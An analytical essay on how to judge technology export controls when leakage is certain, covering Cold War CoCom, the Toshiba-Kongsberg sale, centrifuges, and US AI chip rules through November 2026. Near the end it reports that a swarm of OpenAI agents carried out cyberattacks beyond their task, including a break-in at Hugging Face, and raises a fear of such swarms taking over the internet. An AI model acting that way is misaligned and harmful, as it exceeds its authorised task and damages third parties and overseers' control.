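# How to Judge Whether Technology Export Controls Work When Some Leakage Is Certain

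## What a technology denial regime is and how it leaks

An export control is a law that lets a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave its territory, and who abroad may receive them. A denial regime is a set of such controls, usually maintained jointly by several states, meant to keep a technology from a named target. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran one against the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Since 2022, the United States has led another, which restricts China's access to the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make those chips.

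Such regimes leak. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a survey of 174 cases of economic pressure since 1914, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) observed that Germany got supplies from Eastern Europe and neutral neighbours in both world wars, even once the Allies were cooperating closely. Even the top score on their four-point scale of international cooperation allows for significant leaks through neutral countries, and they suspect that trying to stop all leakage may be hopeless. Governments know this when they impose controls, so a smuggled chip is little evidence of whether a policy worked, unless the policy was meant to stop every chip.

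### How an export control works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls on goods that have both civilian and military uses. Steinfeld explains in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that some of these controls attach to items and others to buyers. The bureau's control list describes products by their technical characteristics, and an exporter needs a licence, a government permit for that trade, to send a listed item to a restricted destination. The bureau's Entity List names companies and people who may receive specified items only under licence.

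How much a licence requirement restricts sales depends on how officials review applications. They weigh each sale on its merits under case-by-case review. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows why the sale deserves an exception. When the bureau put SMIC, China's largest contract chip manufacturer, on the Entity List in December 2020, it applied a presumption of denial to items that only the makers of the most advanced chips need. A government can therefore loosen a regime a great deal by changing how it reviews applications, without removing any product from the control list, as the Trump administration did for one class of AI chips in January 2026.

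Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls also cover goods made in other countries with US technology, equipment or software. Makers of advanced chips can hardly avoid American software and machines, so the rule lets Washington block a sale between two foreign companies. Steinfeld counts eight versions of the rule, most of them from after 2018.

The bureau can add a company to the Entity List without first inviting public comment, and it hears appeals against its own refusals, but it can still be slow to act. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. According to press reports, Megaspeed's listing stalled for months before the Commerce Department acted on 23 November 2026.

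### The routes by which technology leaks

Leakage is any route, legal or illegal, by which the target still gets the controlled technology or the use of it. The simplest case is smuggling, which means shipping a controlled item illegally. Transshipment sends goods through a third country to a barred destination, which is why controls on one country tend to spread to others. A year after its first large set of chip controls on China, the United States extended the restrictions to 43 more countries, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

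Espionage can supply a whole industry with one stolen design or piece of software, because copies cost almost nothing to make, whereas a smuggled chip serves only one machine. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are an extreme example, since anyone with a copy can run the model.

Some leakage is legal. A target that expects controls can buy goods before they take effect, and CSIS reports significant stockpiling in China around the time of the first chip rules. Stockpiles get used up and become outdated, so they delay a control's effect more than they cancel it.

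Foreign substitutes can last longer. The target may buy from suppliers outside the regime (trade diversion) or replace imports with its own production (import substitution). In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, another Chinese company, although the controls' threshold for advanced manufacturing was 14 to 16 nanometres (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). A supplier inside the regime can also redesign a product to fit under the legal limit. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, slowed the data links of two controlled chips, the A100 and H100, and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800.

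Remote use requires no item to cross the target's border. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a data centre in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity remotely, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Until the rules changed in November 2026, a company barred from buying a chip could therefore still lawfully rent time on one.

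Each leakage route needs a different remedy. A government needs investigators to counter smuggling, and it needed a new rule before it could restrict rented computing. It has only diplomacy to use against a rival supplier in a country outside the regime. Against the target country's own industry, it has only whatever control it still holds over that industry's machines and materials. Newspapers tend to report counts of smuggled goods, which cover only one of these routes.

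### Four aims and a baseline

Governments that accept some leakage may still have quite different aims for a denial regime. Full denial means that no controlled item reaches the target. Delay means that the target reaches a capability later than it would have without the controls. Raising costs means that the target spends more money or effort on the same capability. Degradation means that the target makes do with worse or fewer goods than it would have had.

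A hypothetical case shows how much these can differ. Suppose a country would have bought 100,000 current AI chips this year at $30,000 each without controls. If it gets the same chips this year for $60,000 each, the controls have only raised its costs. If it gets them at the original price two years late, the controls have delayed it. If it has to settle for 100,000 chips that run at half the speed, the controls have degraded its computing power. If it gets only 5,000 chips, all smuggled, the controls have failed to achieve full denial, but the country has only a twentieth of the chips it would have bought.

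Each of these verdicts depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the controls. Here, that is the 100,000 chips that the country never bought. Analysts can't observe the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it, and comparing chip supplies before and after the controls is a poor way to do that. Chips improve every year and AI companies buy more of them, so a target's computing power can grow steadily even when controls are working well. A shortage can also have causes unrelated to export law. Analysts also have to account for how the target reacts to the controls. If a ban prompts it to build a chip industry that it would otherwise have neglected, that industry's output counts against the ban.

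Officials sometimes pursue several of these aims at once. On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first large set of chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser named three goals within a few sentences. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that the United States had earlier been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He credited that year's restrictions on Russia with inflicting tremendous costs and forcing Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that such controls could impose costs on adversaries and, over time, degrade their battlefield capabilities.

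A lead, a cost and a degraded capability require different evidence, and Sullivan did not rank or quantify them. The lead is the hardest to attribute to export controls because it also grows when the leading country speeds up. Sullivan's strategy began with investment at home, including $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research, and then turned to attracting foreign scientists and engineers. If the American lead widened after 2022, those policies could account for part of it. Delay, in the strict sense, is only how much later the target country reaches the same capability.

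### What sanctions scholars measure

Most research on whether economic pressure works is about sanctions meant to hurt a country until its government changes a policy, not about technology denial. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, distinguishes such sanctions from economic warfare. In his usage, economic sanctions lower a country's general welfare in order to coerce its government, so the measure of pressure is lost national income. Economic warfare weakens an adversary's economy in order to weaken its armed forces, so the measure is military production. A strategic embargo is a special case of economic warfare that withholds particular critical goods to prevent or delay improvements in the adversary's military capabilities.

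A technology denial regime is a strategic embargo in this sense. Pape left embargoes out of his count of sanctions because the state that imposes one does not offer to lift it in return for a concession. He illustrates the difference with the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War, which was a success or a failure depending on the purpose it is judged against. It succeeded as economic warfare because it contributed to Germany's military defeat, but it failed as a sanction because hardship did not lead the German public to press its government to surrender.

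The best-known scoring system comes from Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, who began their survey in the 1980s. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the country imposing sanctions achieved its goals, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. According to the 2007 edition, a 9 means that the goals were partly achieved and the sanctions contributed substantially, while a 16 means that sanctions were decisive in a successful outcome. A 1 means a clear failure, which may even have left the sanctioning country worse off. In the 1990 edition, 40 of 115 cases counted as successes, a rate reported as 34 percent.

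Pape reviewed those 40 cases and accepted only five as successes. In 18 of the others, he argued, military force (including foreign-backed coups) or the threat of it had settled the matter. In eight, the target never made the concession. Six were trade disputes, and he could not decide on the remaining three. By his count, the success rate for the full list of cases was about 4 percent.

Much of the gap comes from definitions, which also affect the results in later data. *Chapter 3 Sanctions Effectiveness* reproduces a table by Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) that covers 1,412 episodes. Sanctions worked in 27 percent of them if only a target's full or partial surrender counts as success and every case with no recorded outcome counts as failure. The figure is 56 percent if negotiated settlements also count as success and cases with no recorded outcome are excluded.

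David Baldwin, a political scientist whose *Economic Statecraft* (1985) shaped much of this debate, wanted a wider standard that also credited sanctions with other achievements, such as showing resolve to third countries. According to Pape, Baldwin considered imposing costs on a target that refuses to comply a partial success. Pape replied that sanctions could never fail under this definition, which makes any theory about them impossible to test. The same problem applies to export controls meant to raise costs. Almost any control costs the target something, so a government that claims success on this ground should say how much cost it intended to impose.

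Part of that account comes from Baldwin's other demand, that a policy instrument be judged by comparing its costs and benefits with those of the alternatives. He feared that a president whose advisers had misdescribed economic tools might go to war for lack of better information. Pape set the comparison with force aside as a separate question, but for export controls it can hardly be separate. Suppose a control delays a rival by six months and costs the exporting country's firms several billion dollars in sales. Whether that is a good result depends on what other measures could have caused the same delay and how much they would have cost.

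The Hufbauer scores cover technology denial but measure it poorly. One of the study's five goal categories is impairing a target's military potential, which includes CoCom's controls. But the 1990 edition had only ten cases in that category and counted two as successes, the wars against Germany in 1914 and against Germany and Japan in 1939. Pape attributed both to military defeat. Hufbauer and colleagues also reason that sanctions work when defying them hurts the target more than complying would, but a denial regime usually makes no demand that the target could comply with. The controls may be scored as a failure because the target's government hardened its policy, even if its engineers fell years behind. The four-step scale also cannot distinguish a one-year delay from a five-year delay. The study's practice of scoring the outcome and the sanctions' contribution separately is still useful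 for judging denial, because a target can fall behind for reasons unrelated to the controls.

### US controls on AI chips from 2022 to 2026

The rules that the United States issued on 7 October 2022 amounted, in Steinfeld's judgement, to an embargo on technology that Chinese firms could use to make advanced chips or supercomputers. They covered the chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them and the components of those machines. CSIS describes this as a sequence in which each layer blocked a way around the one before. A chip was controlled if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia's A800 and H800 were not controlled because their link speeds were below the limit.

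On 17 October 2023 the government closed that gap. It removed the limit on link speed and lowered the threshold for total processing performance, the official measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do, from 4,800 to 1,600. It also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, to catch small but efficient designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security said both years' rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make those critical for military advantage.

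New rules in December 2024 extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI chips, and added 140 companies to the Entity List. The rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. This rule created a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and placed the first export controls on model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

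The new administration changed course several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to fit the 2023 limits. In July it reversed itself and said it would grant the licences. On 13 January 2026 it moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20.

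Under the January rule, chip sales to China may not exceed half the volume of equivalent shipments to users in the United States, and they may not materially delay American orders. The seller has to identify who will use the chips, including remote users. The chips also have to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff. Some researchers estimated that the rule would allow just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to make that year. Tang and Tran doubted that American officials could check compliance inside China. They also found it unclear whether the government meant to cap Chinese capability, to slow its growth or merely to shape the conditions under which it develops.

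On 16 November 2026 the administration addressed rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo. A data centre that later starts serving these companies also needs a licence, and one that already served them has 90 days to get one.

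The threshold for a significant volume is a total processing performance of 12,000,000. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), another law firm's alert, says the threshold applies to the combined total of linked data centres. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100-equivalents, the unit analysts use to add up chips of different kinds.

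The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be sent on to other countries. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also leaves chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. It formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, which no longer have their own entry on the control list. The new rule took effect on 19 November, and the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

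The November rule is broad but does not attempt full denial. Officials will review licence applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. Chinese companies may rent compute below the threshold, and the licence requirement exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the restrictions "will undermine the ability" of Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips, a goal closer to degradation or delay than to denial.

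The US government has not decided what it wants export controls to achieve. Rhodium Group describes two camps. One, which includes the AI company Anthropic, holds that AI systems may soon do most of the work of building their successors, and that the United States has only a short time to use its advantage in compute to decide the outcome. The other, which includes Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, expects tighter controls to speed up China's own chip industry and would rather keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. If Chinese companies stopped using American chips and fell a year further behind, the first camp would call the controls a success and the second a failure.

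## The view that success means full denial

Full denial is the strictest of the four aims, and few people defend it for every product, because some leakage is certain. It makes the most sense when a buyer needs only one unit of the product.

With a first-unit good, the first unit provides most of the capability. A single stolen code book, for example, reveals the whole code. The capability from a quantity good, such as army trucks or the chips that train large AI models, depends on how many the target gets. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a 1987 review of Soviet efforts to obtain Western technology, made a similar distinction. Its expert panel thought that losing a few units of most products would have little military significance. To copy an advanced chip, for instance, Soviet engineers needed a manufacturing process that they could not work out from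 the chip itself. The panel made an exception for what it called keystone equipment, meaning machines that make other goods in quantity, such as precision grinders for ball bearings.

Defenders of full denial also distrust official discretion. CoCom members could ask one another for permission to sell a controlled item, and *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of CoCom with today's controls on China, reports thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. Each exception made the next one easier to request. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, when a French sale of milling machines to the Soviet Union broke the rules, France excused it as only "slightly above" the limit. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine had been turning Soviet buyers away but reconsidered when it learned of the sale.

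An official who refuses every application has nothing to bargain over. Marco Rubio, then a senator, wanted a blanket presumption of denial for critical technology going to anyone in China, which is about as close to full denial as licensing policy comes. Controls that allow discretion can be traded away in negotiations. In 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals.

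### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

Toshiba Machine's sale to the Soviet Union became the most notorious export control violation of the 1980s. Wicken (1988), in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, traces it to the autumn of 1979, when a Soviet trade agency sought computer-controlled milling machines. Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high and could move along nine axes at once, so it could cut the complicated curves of a ship's propeller. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, sold the electronic controllers for about $2 million.

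CoCom restricted machine tools with more than two axes. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) recounts that Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg therefore lied to their governments, declaring two-axis equipment for a civilian site in Leningrad. Customs officers could not check the machines against the paperwork, and the machines arrived at a Leningrad shipyard in 1983 and 1984. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (King's College London, 2014) lists four more machines, each with five axes, which Toshiba Machine sold for $10.7 million and passed off as drilling equipment. By one account, the scheme came to light only because an employee of the trading firm that had arranged it tried to extort money for his silence, failed, and wrote to CoCom in December 1985.

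Navies find submarines largely by listening for them, and a propeller makes noise as its blades pass through the disturbed water behind the hull. A more precisely cut propeller is quieter. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) explained that this sale was worse than most because the Soviet Union did not need to copy the machines to benefit from them. One or two machines could make enough propellers to affect the naval balance, and a shipyard could fit the new propellers to old submarines.

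Some in Washington said that the machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its previous level. Wrubel cites a Pentagon official who thought that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to make up for it. On those figures, the cost to the United States was more than a thousand times what the two companies earned from the nine-axis machines.

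The timing does not fit the simplest version of this story. According to *The Third Battle*, a history of American anti-submarine warfare, the first Soviet submarine quiet enough to surprise the US Navy was the Victor III, which entered service in 1978, five years before the machines arrived. Soviet submarines had been getting steadily quieter since the late 1960s. Wicken reports an estimate from Norway's defence research establishment that small improvements were halving the noise every three years. At that rate, noise falls to a twentieth in about 13 years without any sudden breakthrough.

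Wicken judged that the loudest part of a nuclear submarine was its internal machinery, not its propeller. He found that American and Norwegian experts seemed to agree that Soviet craftsmen could finish a quiet propeller by hand, as American yards still largely did. But handwork was slow, and the Soviet navy had about 300 submarines. On this view, the imported machines mainly increased the number of quiet propellers the Soviets could make.

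American officials disagreed about the cause even at the time. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, blamed the machines, while the navy secretary, John Lehman, put much of the blame on John Walker's spy ring, which had sold American naval secrets to Moscow for 17 years. There was also some doubt about which machines mattered. By June 1987, Wrubel notes, American officials had come to believe that the five-axis machines cut the submarine propellers and that the more famous nine-axis ones were for aircraft carriers.

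*The Third Battle* still attributes part of the quieting of Soviet submarines to the imported machines, which it says enabled Soviet yards to make swept-back propellers. These propellers weaken the low, regular tone made by the passing blades. The Akula class combined them with the quieter machinery of the Victor III, and by the mid-1980s it could pass the American network of seabed microphones undetected.

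The published cost estimates are a poor guide to how large that share was. They range from $1 billion to $100 billion, according to King's College London, and some of the people quoting them had budgets to protect. In the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an analyst who had worked on the affair recalled that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for much more spending on submarines.

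Most plausibly, the machines sped up a change that was already under way. Part of the argument for full denial still holds, because a handful of machines could serve a whole fleet, and stopping half of them might have achieved little. But stopping all of them would probably not have kept Soviet submarines noisy permanently.

### The odds of stopping everything

If a target makes n independent attempts to get a controlled item, and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1 percent and n = 500, that is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. An agency that stops 99 of every 100 attempts will therefore almost certainly fail to achieve full denial. To have an even chance of stopping all 500, it would have to reduce p to about 0.14 percent, or one success in 720 attempts. For a 95 percent chance, p would have to be about one in 10,000.

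The chance p that an attempt succeeds is probably higher than 1 percent. Documents that a KGB officer gave to the West in 1981 indicate that Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests for specific Western equipment or papers between 1976 and 1980, half of all the requests. The National Academies panel warned that the documents may exaggerate Soviet successes, and one request could take many attempts, so the figure is not an estimate of p. It is still hard to reconcile with a nearly leakproof regime.

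Real attempts are not independent either. If many of them go through one broker, a single arrest can stop them all, which makes a clean record more likely than the formula implies. A route that works attracts more attempts. Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987. Most were three-axis models that, in Wicken's view, hardly improved Soviet production technology.

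How much the leaks matter depends on how much of the good the target needs. If each of the 500 attempts is a shipment of 200 AI chips, the target is seeking 100,000 chips. At p = 1 percent, about five shipments arrive, so it gets about 1,000 chips, or 1 percent of what it wanted. If each attempt is instead for a machine, and the target needs only one, about five machines arrive, roughly four more than it needs.

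Full denial is therefore the right standard for the machine, but the regime will almost certainly fail to meet it. It is the wrong standard for the chips, because a regime that stops 99 percent of them fails it just as one that stops none does. Some goods belong in both categories. A single chip may be useful to an engineer who wants to study its design, while a company that wants to train a large model needs thousands. Model weights are more like the code book.

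### Gas centrifuges

Nuclear weapons are the field in which full denial seems most reasonable, and the gas centrifuge has been its hardest test. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate the isotope that bombs require. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing this material the most difficult step in building a bomb, and describes how the technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. An enrichment plant needs many centrifuges, so the machines are quantity goods. The design and the skill to build them are first-unit goods, because a state that can make one working centrifuge can make the rest with time and money.

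Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that export controls can no longer stop states from building centrifuges. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and he concludes that nearly any state could now build one without foreign help or materials that an export regime could control. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counted fourteen countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. The machines needed for a bomb had stayed the same for half a century, while ordinary manufacturing had improved enough to make them. A secret centrifuge programme is also very hard to detect.

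If Kemp is right, a regime could achieve full denial, with no controlled item ever crossing the border, and the target could still get its centrifuges. The probability formula does not cover this failure because there is no shipment to intercept.

Kemp himself gives one of the better replies. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, he conceded that a state must still be able to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq had been held back by their own politics and bureaucracy. Barriers to technology can make such weaknesses worse, so controls may still stop the least capable states, though not the others.

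Another reply draws on the spread of centrifuge technology that Wood and colleagues describe. Even if nearly any state could build centrifuges alone, several got the technology from abroad, presumably because foreign help saved them time or spared them mistakes. A control that takes away that help therefore has some value. But this is a case for slowing a programme down, and the programme may still succeed eventually.

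Kemp's own remedy is to address the reasons states want the bomb. He points out that most countries with centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, doubts that a single article will settle the matter, because American nuclear specialists have been arguing about supply and demand since 1945. Restricting supply and reducing demand can also work together, because a government that has to struggle for years to build centrifuges has more time to change its mind.

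### Zero as a target for enforcement

A defender of full denial can accept that some leaks will happen and still want zero as the target, just as police forces do not publish an acceptable number of murders. If an agency announced how many illegal exports of propeller-making machines it would tolerate, exporters would soon ask for a share of that number.

The aftermath of the Toshiba affair lends this some support. Norway proposed to increase its licensing staff by about half and introduce random checks on companies, and Japan raised the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five. Japan also promised to double its export monitors to 80, which most people still thought too few, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* (1987). *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a later report by a National Academies panel, judged that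 better licensing, heavier penalties and companies' own checks had limited illegal sales by manufacturers, although nobody had precise figures. It also found that buyers in third countries were still passing controlled goods to the Soviet bloc in 1990.

But a target of zero leakage for every item does not help an agency decide where to send its inspectors. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Long control lists also made the people who had to follow the rules respect them less. Wicken found that many European engineers and businessmen regarded CoCom's rules as protection for American industry, and he counts this among the reasons Kongsberg's staff broke them.

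Political bargaining can also weaken strict rules. In July 1987 the US Senate voted to shut Toshiba out of the American market. By the following spring, after an expensive lobbying campaign, Congress had all but removed the punishment from its trade bill, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Intense Lobbying Cools U.S. Anger at Toshiba*. There was also a serious case for leniency. A paper in the CIA's public archive argued that mandatory sanctions would make allies less willing to cooperate on export controls, and full denial is impossible without their cooperation.

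A goal of zero leakage is therefore most useful as an instruction to inspectors about a short list of first-unit goods, and much less useful for measuring whether inspectors are improving. Suppose that better enforcement halves p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Over 500 attempts, the chance of a clean record rises only from 0.7 percent to about 8 percent, so the regime will very probably fail the zero-leakage standard again. Yet for a quantity good, the target's illegal supply has fallen by half. For a first-unit good, the target now needs 200 attempts on average to get one success, up from 100. If it makes 100 attempts a year, its expected first success comes a year later.

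## The view that success means delay

People who defend delay argue that the purpose of a control is to make the target wait, because a technological lead is useful while it lasts. On this view, a regime can succeed even if it leaks and the target eventually gets the technology.

*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, applies this argument to AI chips. It calls the late arrival of advanced Chinese systems "exactly the intended outcome of export controls". The brief argues that leaky controls can cause delay because training a large model requires many matching chips working together for weeks. Smuggled chips come in small, irregular batches that rarely match each other, often without warranties or updates. A company can still build a large system with them, but more slowly. Lenders and business partners who fear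 American penalties also pull back.

The brief goes further and treats the black market as proof that the controls work. A black market shows that buyers can't get all the chips they want legally, but not how much the controls delay their models.

### The gap and the delay

Suppose an American lab builds a model with some new capability in January and a Chinese lab matches it in September. The gap is eight months. If the Chinese lab would have matched it in May without export controls, the controls caused four months of delay, and the other four months have other causes, such as less money or experience. If the Chinese lab would have needed until September anyway, the controls caused no delay. The delay can also be longer than the gap. If the Chinese lab would have built such a model first, in the previous November, the controls delayed it by ten months.

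Cold War estimates of how many years Soviet technology trailed the West's are gaps in this sense, as are most figures people quote for Chinese AI. In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead in frontier models at six to nine months. He added that it could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies had not used distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

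Chhabra's second figure is a counterfactual, but it estimates the damage from one leak and comes from a company that the leak harms. To measure the delay that chip controls caused, an analyst would need to know how far behind Chinese labs would be if they could buy all the chips they wanted.

### From a compute ratio to months

Compute is easier to estimate than the date on which a model would have appeared in another world, so arguments about delay often start from a ratio. The leader has R times as much compute as the follower. If the leader's compute doubles every T months, it was half of today's level T months ago and a quarter of today's level 2T months ago. It was at the follower's present level n doublings ago, where 2^n = R. That number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of R, so the gap in time is:

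months = T × log2(R)

If the follower's compute grows at the same rate, the follower will also need that many months to reach the leader's present level.

Juniewicz and You (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which makes T about 9 months. A sixfold gap then equals 9 × 2.58, or about 23 months, and a twelvefold gap equals 9 × 3.58, or about 32 months. Rhodium Group gives these ratios for the American advantage in 2027, with the higher one applying if the United States tightens its controls and enforces them well.

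Doubling the ratio adds one doubling time, so on these assumptions a control that halves the target's compute delays it by nine months, whether the gap was previously twofold or fiftyfold. The delay that a control causes, as distinct from the whole gap, is T × log2(compute the target would have had / compute it has). If tighter controls are the only difference between Rhodium's two ratios, they account for nine of the 32 months.

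The choice of T matters because a given ratio represents less time when compute grows faster. The nine-month figure describes newly sold chips, whereas Rhodium's ratios compare all the compute available to each side. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, also for Epoch AI, found that the total stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. With T = 7, the sixfold gap represents about 18 months and the twelvefold gap about 25.

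The first of the formula's two assumptions is that both sides' compute grows at the same rate. If the follower has a sixth of the leader's compute and doubles it only every 12 months, it will take 31 months to reach the leader's present level, even though the leader passed the follower's present level just 23 months ago. The leader will have moved further ahead during those 31 months.

The second assumption is that a model's capability depends on compute alone, and the evidence is against it. If it were true, Chinese models would be about a year and a half to two years behind, two or three times the gap Chhabra estimates.

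One reason for the difference is that national totals are a poor guide to what a single lab can do. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China can match American models if it concentrates enough chips in one place. It judged that China had enough chips to equal the largest American training runs when those runs used about 100,000. Concentration gets harder as the runs grow, and on current trends a single frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A country with much less compute can therefore keep up in training while falling behind in everything else, such as serving customers and testing research ideas.

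Comparing labs instead of countries shortens the calculated gap. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, but that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. At a nine-month doubling time, these ratios correspond to gaps of about 29 and 16 months.

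Labs that are short of compute also try to use it more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. But a lab with the compute that the leader had two years ago can use methods that researchers have published since, and it can distil the leader's newest models.

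Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, argues that compute will matter more over time. Labs with more compute can run more experiments and so discover more efficient methods, and this effect should strengthen as AI models do more of the research. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both distillation and evasion of the chip controls. That estimate is close to the formula's result for a sixfold gap, and it suggests that leakage causes much of the difference between the compute gap and the model gap. But switching between the two Epoch AI doubling times alone changes the formula's result by five months, so the agreement is weak support for Anthropic's figure.

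### What the time is for

How much a few months are worth depends on what the leader can do with them. The most prominent answer in late 2026 comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In it, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that companies increase their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

In 2023, he thought similar proposals made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from them. Current models can do both. He now believes that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that researchers use the time to improve alignment methods, which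 aim to make AI systems behave as intended.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building new AI. Around the same time, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If he is right about the speed of progress, even a delay too short to affect most technologies much could be very important for AI.

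His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each AI company. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human help. He also wants the United States to pursue coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

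Export controls matter to this plan because a leader that slows down alone may lose its lead. As Rhodium Group puts the argument, the United States can risk pacing its own development only if China slows down too. Under this plan, controls can succeed without widening the gap between the two countries. If controls delay Chinese labs by a year and American labs spend that year moving more slowly, the gap stays the same, and anyone who judged the controls by the gap would conclude that they had achieved nothing.

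Parrack tried to work out how much the United States could slow down without falling behind China. Extra compute speeds up research less than proportionally, because researchers can't do everything in parallel, and he estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the speed when both labs' models are equally capable. By that estimate, an American lab could work at just over half its full speed and still match its Chinese counterpart. He also thinks a steadier pace may lose little time, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. The 1.9 figure is rough and would shrink if Chinese labs got more chips, so a government that planned to slow down would depend more heavily on its export controls.

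Others want to use a lead to sprint rather than to pace development. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, argues that the United States should accelerate once AI starts building AI. Delaying China helps with either approach, but a lab can't use the same six months for both.

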